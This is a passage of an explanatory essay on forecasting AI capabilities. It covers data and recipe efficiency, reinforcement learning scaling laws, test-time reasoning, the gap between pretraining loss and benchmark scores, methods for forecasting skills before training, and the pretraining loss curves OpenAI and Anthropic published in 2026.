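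The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the earliest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on much more of the web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, they found that six years of improvements in training text had made training 12.0 times more efficient, meaning that a model trained on the newer text needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same score. Six years of improvements in training recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44 times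 over the six years, or 1.9 times a year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a much faster rate of algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year. At that rate, a 44-fold gain would take little more than two years. They made the estimate using the statistical framework they developed, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho and colleagues' estimate includes improvements in post-training because they compared finished models, whereas Patel and Han's covers only pretraining. Patel and Han's models were also tiny. Their whole compute budget of 10¹⁹ operations would be enough for about six training steps of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

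That small scale probably also affects how much data and methods each contribute. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to spare for useless material, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also point out that many improvements in network design mainly made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, rather than saving compute. An experiment at 10¹⁹ operations can't measure that benefit. So the finding that data contributed about three times as much as methods may not hold for the largest models.

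### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds skill without changing the base model's loss, and researchers have looked for a scaling law for it.

The best-known one comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues. They describe the share of problems a model solves, R, as an S-shaped function of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C:

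R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The invented example below has a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 processor-hours and a B of 1. The last column shows a power law with the same ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining gap to it.

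| Compute (processor-hours) | S-shaped curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 55.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 57.5% |

With a power law, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the one before, while with an S-shaped curve the gains start small, grow, and then shrink. Someone who saw only the first two rows for the S-shaped curve might conclude that reinforcement learning barely works.

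Khatri and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because it gave much more stable fits than a power law. They generally left out roughly the first 1,500 processor-hours of each run, and measured the pass rate on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The curve therefore describes how well a model learns the kind of task it trains on, not how far that learning carries over to other tasks.

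It is also hard to predict when the pass rate will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped law with a simpler one in which the pass rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both accounted for more than 99% of the variation on average, because most runs end long before the curve flattens. In mathematics, extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but less reliable for coding and planning. A developer who plans to use a hundred times as much compute can't tell from such a fit whether the pass rate will keep rising at the same rate against the logarithm of compute.

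How much this stage improves a model also depends on the model it starts with. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments a larger mixture-of-experts model matched an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, then surpassed it. This gives some support to Pachocki, who describes other training methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces. But even if he is right, pretraining loss doesn't measure how much of that intelligence a developer has harnessed.

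### More compute for each answer

A model can also solve more problems, without any change to its parameters, by writing out intermediate steps. It does about the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, so if a user asks for 47 × 86 and it has to answer immediately, it must do the whole multiplication within that limit. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, those results become part of its input, and it only has to add them to get 4,042.

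The loss doesn't reflect the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, because it measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. If the text has 4,042 straight after an equals sign, the model must predict that number without writing out its working first. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI also says that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

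Repeated attempts help in a similar way. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of twenty attempts will succeed about 99% of the time. The user still needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as running a program against its tests.

Models differ in how much they gain from extra reasoning tokens, and reinforcement learning can teach them to use those tokens better. A model that has learned to check its work and start again after a mistake will benefit from writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning, while one that repeats itself won't. Researchers at METR have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss barely changes (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

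### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

These numbers originally come from an article Kaplan wrote for Anthropic in response to the losses Pachocki had published for OpenAI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

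| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The summary labels the index "AECI", so the scores probably come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and o1 142.7. These scores are too close to the summary's to affect the comparison.

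Epoch AI estimates that models that don't reason before answering improve by 6 points a year. At that pace, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released o3 about eleven months after GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 is an even stronger example. It had a clearly lower loss than o1 or o3 but scored below both, so ranking these models by loss would put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 did score ten points higher than GPT-4o, which also answers without long reasoning. This fits the view that a lower loss brings more skill when post-training is similar.

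Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

We can't tell from comparing GPT-4o and o3 how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer answers. OpenAI said that while developing o3 it increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at test time by another factor of ten. The two also work together, since the model learns how to use the reasoning through reinforcement learning.

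OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz notes that the company admits the amount of held-out text was small. Two models with the same loss on that code might still differ in how well they predict history books or legal contracts. These limits are unlikely to account for much of a 22-point gap, especially since o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o to three decimal places.

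### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

A few pairs of models from one company can't show how common this is. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov looked for the same effect in models from many developers. Open-weight models suit this comparison because anyone can download them and measure their loss on the same text.

Ivanov used 19 reasoning models for which both an ECI score and the base model were available. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after the models' training data ended, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula:

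ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The constant c is the expected difference in score between two models with the same loss that were released a year apart. Its fitted value was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

For comparison, Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight models had improved by 13.3 points a year since reasoning models arrived. By this estimate, models with a fixed loss, which improved by 6.9 points a year, did so about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%).

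Ivanov got much the same result whether measuring the loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other texts. This matters because OpenAI measured it only on code, and critics had objected that newer models train on more code. Restricting the analysis to one developer's models changed the estimate more, but still within the margin of error.

Release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months and didn't show up in the loss. That includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also any training aimed at the benchmarks themselves, so the 6.9 points can't be credited to one cause. A high R² is also weaker evidence with only 19 models.

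Ivanov is unsure whether the result also holds for the leading closed models, particularly if developers agreed to limit loss and put all their effort into post-training and test-time compute. A developer could also raise a model's measured loss without making it much less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that appear in the text, but it could be excellent at almost everything else.

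The estimate is also much lower than the 22 points OpenAI gained in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3. One reason is that Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the step from ordinary models to reasoning ones. OpenAI gained 15.5 of the 22 points in that step, from GPT-4o to o1.

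## How well can a skill be forecast before the model is trained?

Developers can often forecast a model's score on an existing test to within a few percentage points if smaller models trained in the same way do better than chance on it. When the smaller models score zero, the usual methods fail, though since 2024 researchers have found some ways to make forecasts in this case. All of these methods require a test that someone has already written, so they can't identify skills that nobody has thought to test.

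### Does one gain predict the next?

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used published scores to test whether the tasks that improved most between a small and a medium-sized language model also improved most between the medium-sized model and a large one. One would expect this if some tasks are easier for language models than others.

How much a task had improved by the time Gopher reached 7 billion parameters had almost no correlation with how much it improved from 7 billion to 280 billion, on either BIG-bench or MMLU. Gains between the smaller Gopher models and the largest were equally poor predictors of the gain from Gopher to Chinchilla. For Google's PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion.

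Random error makes this result hard to interpret, because the medium-sized model's score enters both gains. If that score is too high by chance, the first gain looks too large and the next one too small. Scores made of pure noise would give a correlation of −0.5 between the two gains. The author therefore argued that noise couldn't explain a correlation of zero. Some commenters concluded instead that the gains must have had enough real persistence to offset the noise. The author had considered this but thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel out every time.

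Scores on many MMLU subjects were noisy because each subject has only about 100 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 5 points.

Even without noise, successive gains need not be correlated when scores follow regular curves. Suppose that scores on every task follow an S-shaped curve, but the curves start to rise at different model sizes. Three increasingly large models might score 5%, 10% and 55% on a hard task and 40%, 90% and 95% on an easy one. The hard task has a small gain followed by a large one, and the easy task has the reverse, but someone who knew the curves could forecast both. The author later converted the Gopher scores to log-odds, which straightens many S-shaped curves, and still found no correlation. But the smaller models had scored near chance on MMLU, so there was hardly any curve to straighten.

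The analysis is good evidence against forecasting performance on a task from its latest gain, but much weaker evidence against forecasting it from a curve fitted to many models' results.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described such forecasts. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the loss of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, measuring the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of training. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

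OpenAI also forecast a skill, writing short Python functions, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The test was HumanEval, where a program checks whether each function works. OpenAI used the formula

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are constants to fit. Suppose that a small model solves each problem in 5% of its attempts. Minus the logarithm of 0.05 is 3.0. If ten times the compute cuts this number by 30%, a thousand times the compute cuts it to 3.0 × 0.7³, or 1.03, which is a pass rate of 36%.

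OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It reported that the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the rest. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

This method needs small models that occasionally succeed. OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model used in it could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. Measuring a pass rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of attempts.

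OpenAI also named Hindsight Neglect as a capability that remained hard to predict. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Accuracy had fallen as OpenAI's models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

HumanEval gives a pass rate that can be very small without being zero. On a multiple-choice test, weak models score at the level of guessing, and the probabilities of the wrong options make scores hard to predict, as Schaeffer and colleagues found. Many forecasters therefore take two steps:

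1. Use small models to fit the relationship between training compute and loss, often the loss on the test's correct answers, and extend it to the planned model.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy, and read off the planned model's score.

A small error in the first step can become a large one in the second. Imagine a test with four options per question, on which

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(20(L − 0.8)))

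where L is the loss. The table shows what happens if the true loss turns out 5% higher than the forecast.

| Forecast loss | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.60 | 98.7% | 97.6% |

An error in the predicted loss hardly matters at the ends of the curve. In the middle, accuracy falls by 3.75 percentage points for every 0.01 increase in loss, so an error of 0.04 changes the predicted accuracy by about 14 points. The forecaster can also misplace the curve. If its midpoint is really at a loss of 0.76 instead of 0.80, the accuracy of the model in the middle row drops to 38%.

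Meta used this method to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, the school science test, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The team fitted the first step to models trained with up to 10²² operations. For the second, it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. The largest Llama 3 model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest model in the first step, yet the forecast was only slightly too low.

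The distance is impressive, but the team reported only this benchmark. The model scored 96.9% on it after post-training, which suggests that the forecast fell near the flat top of the curve, where an error in loss changes the predicted score least.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on more benchmarks. A ladder is a series of small models trained to forecast the performance of a large one. Their whole ladder took 0.45% of the compute used to train the target, OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 3 points on three tests of common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA). They were worse on tests where scores varied more, including ARC Challenge, which Meta had used to show that its forecast worked.

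### How many tasks follow a simple curve?

By 2025, researchers were reaching opposite conclusions about whether such forecasts work in general, partly because they had chosen different tasks.

Gadre and colleagues reported in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) that error averaged over many tasks fell predictably as the loss fell. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed those results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), looking at each of the 46 tasks separately. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge.

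Both teams can be right, because averaging over tasks removes much of the noise. One of the tasks has only 103 questions with four options each, so the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of 4.3 points, which could easily hide a real improvement of a few points.

The 39% also depends on what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues required accuracy to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted tasks with a sharp, S-shaped rise as failures because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. But a forecaster may still predict these tasks well with results from some models on the rising part and a formula that can fit a curve.

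Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used such a formula. It is much like the one OpenAI used for HumanEval, but applies to a benchmark's overall accuracy, Q:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

The researchers ran their experiments on 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. On larger models left out of the fit, the formula's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on the GSM8K word problems.

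Forecasting the skill without first predicting the loss seemed more accurate. In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues found an average error of 1.5 points for their formula and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the gap to first-step errors growing in the second step. On ARC Challenge, a two-step curve that fitted the small models well still mispredicted the larger ones.

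Forecasting from loss may be part of the problem. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares ordinary loss with other measures that a forecaster might extrapolate. On ARC Challenge, the typical error was 13.1 points for forecasts from loss, 7.1 for forecasts from compute, and 2.2 for forecasts from the best alternative measure. The last figure is optimistic because it comes from whichever measure did best on that test.

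Krajewski and colleagues made the task easier than Lourie and colleagues had. They picked twelve popular benchmarks and fitted the formula only to runs that beat guessing by at least 5 points. In the main test, every model had the same ratio of training tokens to parameters and the same mix of text, a tenth of it from a dataset of mathematical reasoning. These choices make sense for a developer planning a larger version of an existing model, but they also mean we shouldn't expect an error as small as 2 points on a task picked at random. Likewise, 39% isn't the share of all tasks that anyone could ever forecast.

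### How far ahead can a forecast reach?

Krajewski and colleagues forecast the performance of models trained with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Developers often want to forecast performance at much larger multiples.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how forecasts worsen as they extrapolate further. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on mathematical problems that required the models to write out an answer. They then repeatedly forecast the performance of the model trained with the most compute from those trained with less, each time including models closer to it in the fit.

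For a single attempt per problem on GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Even then, forecasts of −ln(pass rate) were off by around 10%, so a model that solves 10% of the problems might be forecast to solve about 8% or 13%.

The team also tried replacing compute in the formula with the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. On GSM8K, the formula's constants barely changed even when the fit used only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Despite this stability, the final forecasts were only about as accurate as those based on compute. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the formula's exponent became stable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

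OpenAI had forecast successfully across a thousandfold gap in compute. Its models were probably more consistent, since it had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales. It had also grouped the problems by difficulty, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest testing how much that helps.

The models in the fit also need to cover a wide enough range of losses. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Lourie and colleagues saw no trend in one collection of models and a clearer one in another. The models in the first collection had losses too similar to reveal a trend.

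A developer who waits until the training run has started doesn't have to extrapolate as far. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on data from 144 training runs of open models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network forecast accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 points. S-shaped curves fitted to each task had an error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss.

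Part of the advantage came from using the probabilities of 256,000 individual tokens, as a version that received only their average was less accurate. This fits the earlier finding that an average loss can hide changes in particular skills.

However, an error of 2 points is less impressive on tests where scores vary little. On MMLU, guessing the average score of the models in the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. The method also comes too late to help a developer decide whether to start a run, but it could help them decide whether to stop a disappointing one, or help them prepare for what the finished model will be able to do.

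### When the data or the methods change

Most successful forecasts concern models that differ only in scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reviewing this work, cites a 2025 result that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the network's design or tokenizer changes. The relationship can shift when the data is different.

Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4 text, both sets of models followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

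Small differences in a test can also affect how predictable its scores are. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in another. The two studies used different numbers of answer options, among other things.

Changing the training data can even stop a skill from developing. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a series of models on C4 alone, their formula still fitted eight general tests well, but the models scored no better than chance on mathematics and code. Fitting curves to the original series, whose training data included code and mathematics, would have led to a wrong forecast of steady gains on those tests.

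Most forecasts leave out post-training, which changes faster than pretraining data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked what scores developers can reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve designed to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute.

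Researchers fitted curves to older models' benchmark scores, aiming for 98% of models with a given amount of compute to score below the curve. They then tested the curves on newer models with similar compute. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of 98%. Compute was therefore a good guide to the best scores developers could achieve on those four benchmarks, at least over the few months between one group of models and the next.

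In mathematics, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, they estimate that it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on the early curve would have greatly overestimated how large a model must be to solve such mathematical problems.

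The curves are more limited than an ordinary forecast. They describe what the most successful developers achieved, so nearly every model falls below them by design. Zhang and colleagues tested the curves on later models, but not on models trained with more compute than those in the fit, so a company planning a model of unprecedented size would still have to extrapolate.

### Seeing a skill before it shows

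All the methods so far struggle when every small model scores zero. One solution is to make more attempts at each problem, but the number needed grows quickly as the pass rate falls, and forecasters have nothing to measure if a small model never solves the problem.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan and colleagues, makes forecasts using existing models from other developers instead of training a series of models for the purpose. Different developers get different amounts of skill from the same compute, so the method infers a few underlying factors from the models' scores and uses these to relate compute to performance on a task.

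Zhang and colleagues found some support for this idea in their data. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across their benchmarks. Only the most important factor rose clearly with compute, which suggests that compute mainly improves a general ability that helps on many tests. A forecaster who uses many models from many developers is more likely to have some on the rising part of a task's curve. But this doesn't help if even the best existing models score zero.

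Fine-tuning can show that a model is close to acquiring a skill. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on varying amounts of data from the task itself and fitted a law that included the amount of data. Setting that amount to zero gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. If two models score 0% on a task, and a little fine-tuning raises one to 20% but leaves the other at 0%, the first is probably closer to acquiring the skill without fine-tuning.

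van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the model's parameters alone and make the test easier. They add part of a correct worked solution to the question, either by showing only its beginning or by hiding a random share of its words. A small model may then get some questions right, and accuracy rises smoothly as the hint grows.

An invented example shows how this helps. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute and H the share of the solution that the model can see, and suppose that

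accuracy = 100% / (1 + e^(−2(x − 23.5) − 6H))

| Training compute (operations) | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 1.8% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10²² | 4.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 88% | 99% |

Without hints, a forecaster with only the two smallest models and 100 questions would probably see only zeros and an occasional lucky answer. The hinted scores are much more informative because they show how much accuracy improves with compute and how much with hints. In this example, seeing the whole solution helps as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. The forecaster can fit the formula to the hinted scores, set H to zero, and predict 27% accuracy for the model trained with 10²³ operations.

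The real formula also has a floor and a ceiling. It assumes that hints and compute trade off at the same rate for small and large models. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this assumption was more accurate for some combinations of models and hints than for others.

They tested the idea on Delphi, an open series of models made for studying scaling. The largest was trained with 10²³ operations and solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. They forecast this score to within 3 percentage points using only models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

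This forecast used a stronger form of hint, which combined the small model's output at each token with that of a better model that could see the solution. The better model's influence was increased step by step. This method works even on models too weak to use a written solution, but it requires a suitable better model with the same tokenizer.

Written hints worked quite well on other models. An ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score of almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version on AIME, a mathematics competition. The true score was 12%, and the forecast from hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

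Those averages come from cases where hints are most useful, because the team left out families in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero without hints. The results for Delphi also depended on training several copies of most models with different random seeds. With one copy of each, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Van Adrichem and colleagues knew the large models' scores when they developed the method, whereas OpenAI had recorded its GPT-4 forecasts in advance.

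### A known test and an unlisted skill

To estimate when a model might be able to break into a company's network, a developer could build a practice network, record a successful attack on it, and measure how much of that attack smaller models need to be given before they can complete the rest. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt in this way, though they tried hints only on single questions. If the method worked, the developer could forecast a dangerous skill while every existing model still failed the full test.

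Gwern's question about which skill comes next remains open, because forecasters have no scores to fit for a skill that nobody has listed. If compute mainly raises one common factor, general ability, a developer might predict that the next model will do better on most tests, including some that don't exist yet. But to predict whether it will be able to do a particular new task, the developer would need to test some models on that task to learn how much general ability it requires.

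The network built by Hu and colleagues can forecast performance on tasks that were absent from its own training data. It still did well when they withheld 13 of the 66 tasks. But it needed the new model's scores on those tasks from the first fifth of the training run, so the tests had to exist by then.

Hints also require a correct solution to draw from, so they can't be written for a task that no person or model has yet solved. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect that, as models improve, it will become harder to write tests that the best models haven't already mastered and that have verified, readable solutions.

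## What do the loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic show?

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining losses for a series of their models, going back to 2022 and 2023 respectively. Pretraining loss has fallen at both companies, and OpenAI's has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than before. Broad capability scores didn't start improving faster at the same time, so a faster fall in loss doesn't reliably indicate faster progress in capabilities. The curves also can't show how loss or capability depends on training compute, because both companies plotted loss against dates.

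### A skill for each level of loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve on 22 November. It covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one model that OpenAI had not released. The company measured every base model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

Pachocki also matched certain levels of loss with the skills that appeared at those levels. The levels below come from a Chinese account of the article, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Most of the descriptions come from another Chinese account, 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026).

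| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Skills that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 0.37 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.40 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models |
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.45 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 0.47 | Solutions to one open mathematical problem after another |
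| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 | Further transformative skills, not yet known |

The second column is e^(−loss), the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token. It rose by only ten percentage points between the first ChatGPT and a model that solves open math problems.

Such a small change can matter because it applies to every token. A drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is 0.15 per token, or 15 over a passage of 100 tokens. The better model therefore gives the whole passage a probability e¹⁵, or about three million, times as high.

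The average loss can also hide larger changes on a few tokens. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second use of a variable's name. If a model predicted nine tokens in ten perfectly, all its loss would come from the remaining tenth. The average loss on those hard tokens would then fall from 9.1 to 7.6, and the probability the model typically gives them would rise 4.5-fold.

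Given this arithmetic, we shouldn't dismiss a drop of 0.15 as trivial. But we can't tell from it whether the model has learned new mathematics or, say, become better at guessing how OpenAI's engineers name their files.

Mathematics is Pachocki's best example because OpenAI kept the test roughly the same while the models changed. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. According to 虎嗅网, solutions suddenly began appearing one after another in staff chat threads when the loss reached about 0.76.

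That is still weak evidence for a threshold at 0.76. OpenAI had few models near that level, so the change could have come anywhere between the model that succeeded and the one before it. A proof is also all-or-nothing, so a model with most of the necessary skills would have produced nothing worth posting. The models that solved the problems had also been through reinforcement learning and could reason at length, neither of which affects the base model's loss.

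Pachocki matched the skills to the levels afterwards, so Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted them. OpenAI's released models had yet to reach the range from 0.68 to 0.70, so skills there could still be predicted. But Pachocki wrote of the skills to expect there, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Almost any impressive new skill would fit that forecast, so it has the same weakness that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found in the strong scaling hypothesis. A much better test would be for OpenAI to name a few tasks that every current model fails and say which of them a model at 0.69 should pass.

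### A break in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI published its data, Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to the losses and release dates, leaving out the unreleased model. The bend fell in February 2026. Loss dropped by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll.

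The loss fell very unevenly over the period the slower rate covers. It dropped by 0.08 between the releases of GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Mowshowitz points out that it then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which reached 0.876. By Mowshowitz's reading, the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the unreleased model.

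The line before February 2026 averages one big drop and a long plateau. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was more than 0.2 a year, which is faster than the rate in 2026. Two release dates are a poor basis for a rate, but the steep part of METR's line also calls for caution because it is based on models released over about nine months.

Forecasts depend heavily on the rate chosen. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's released models would get from Astra's 0.761 to Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 in five to six months, while at 0.022 a year it would take about three to four years.

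### What could have caused it?

One possibility is that AI had begun to speed up the research. Pachocki expects something like this, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining research, comparable to the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. 虎嗅网 describes some of the evidence. Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 23% on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. One researcher who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra said the key insight came from a discussion with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another said an idea for an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change.

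The timing fits the later models better than it fits the break. Any model released in February or March 2026 depended on research from the months before, when OpenAI's agents presumably completed fewer than a quarter of such tasks. The quotes about Codex also concern Astra, which came out nine months after the break.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had been stuck, and several years' improvements then arrived together. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that this should be the default hypothesis. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then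 used the computing capacity it had since built up for a few larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, which would leave time for such a sequence between Spud and Astra.

gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. The criticism seems fair, because a backlog explains both halves of the curve. If OpenAI had released its improvements evenly between GPT-3.5 and Astra, the loss would have fallen by about 0.057 a year, a rate between METR's two slopes. The AI-assistance hypothesis explains the steep half but needs some other reason for the plateau.

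If the fall came from a backlog, it should slow down again in 2027 as the backlog runs out, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, it should continue or get steeper. The unreleased model, which was 0.029 below Astra in the same month, gives no sign of a slowdown so far, but a company's unreleased models are always ahead of its released ones.

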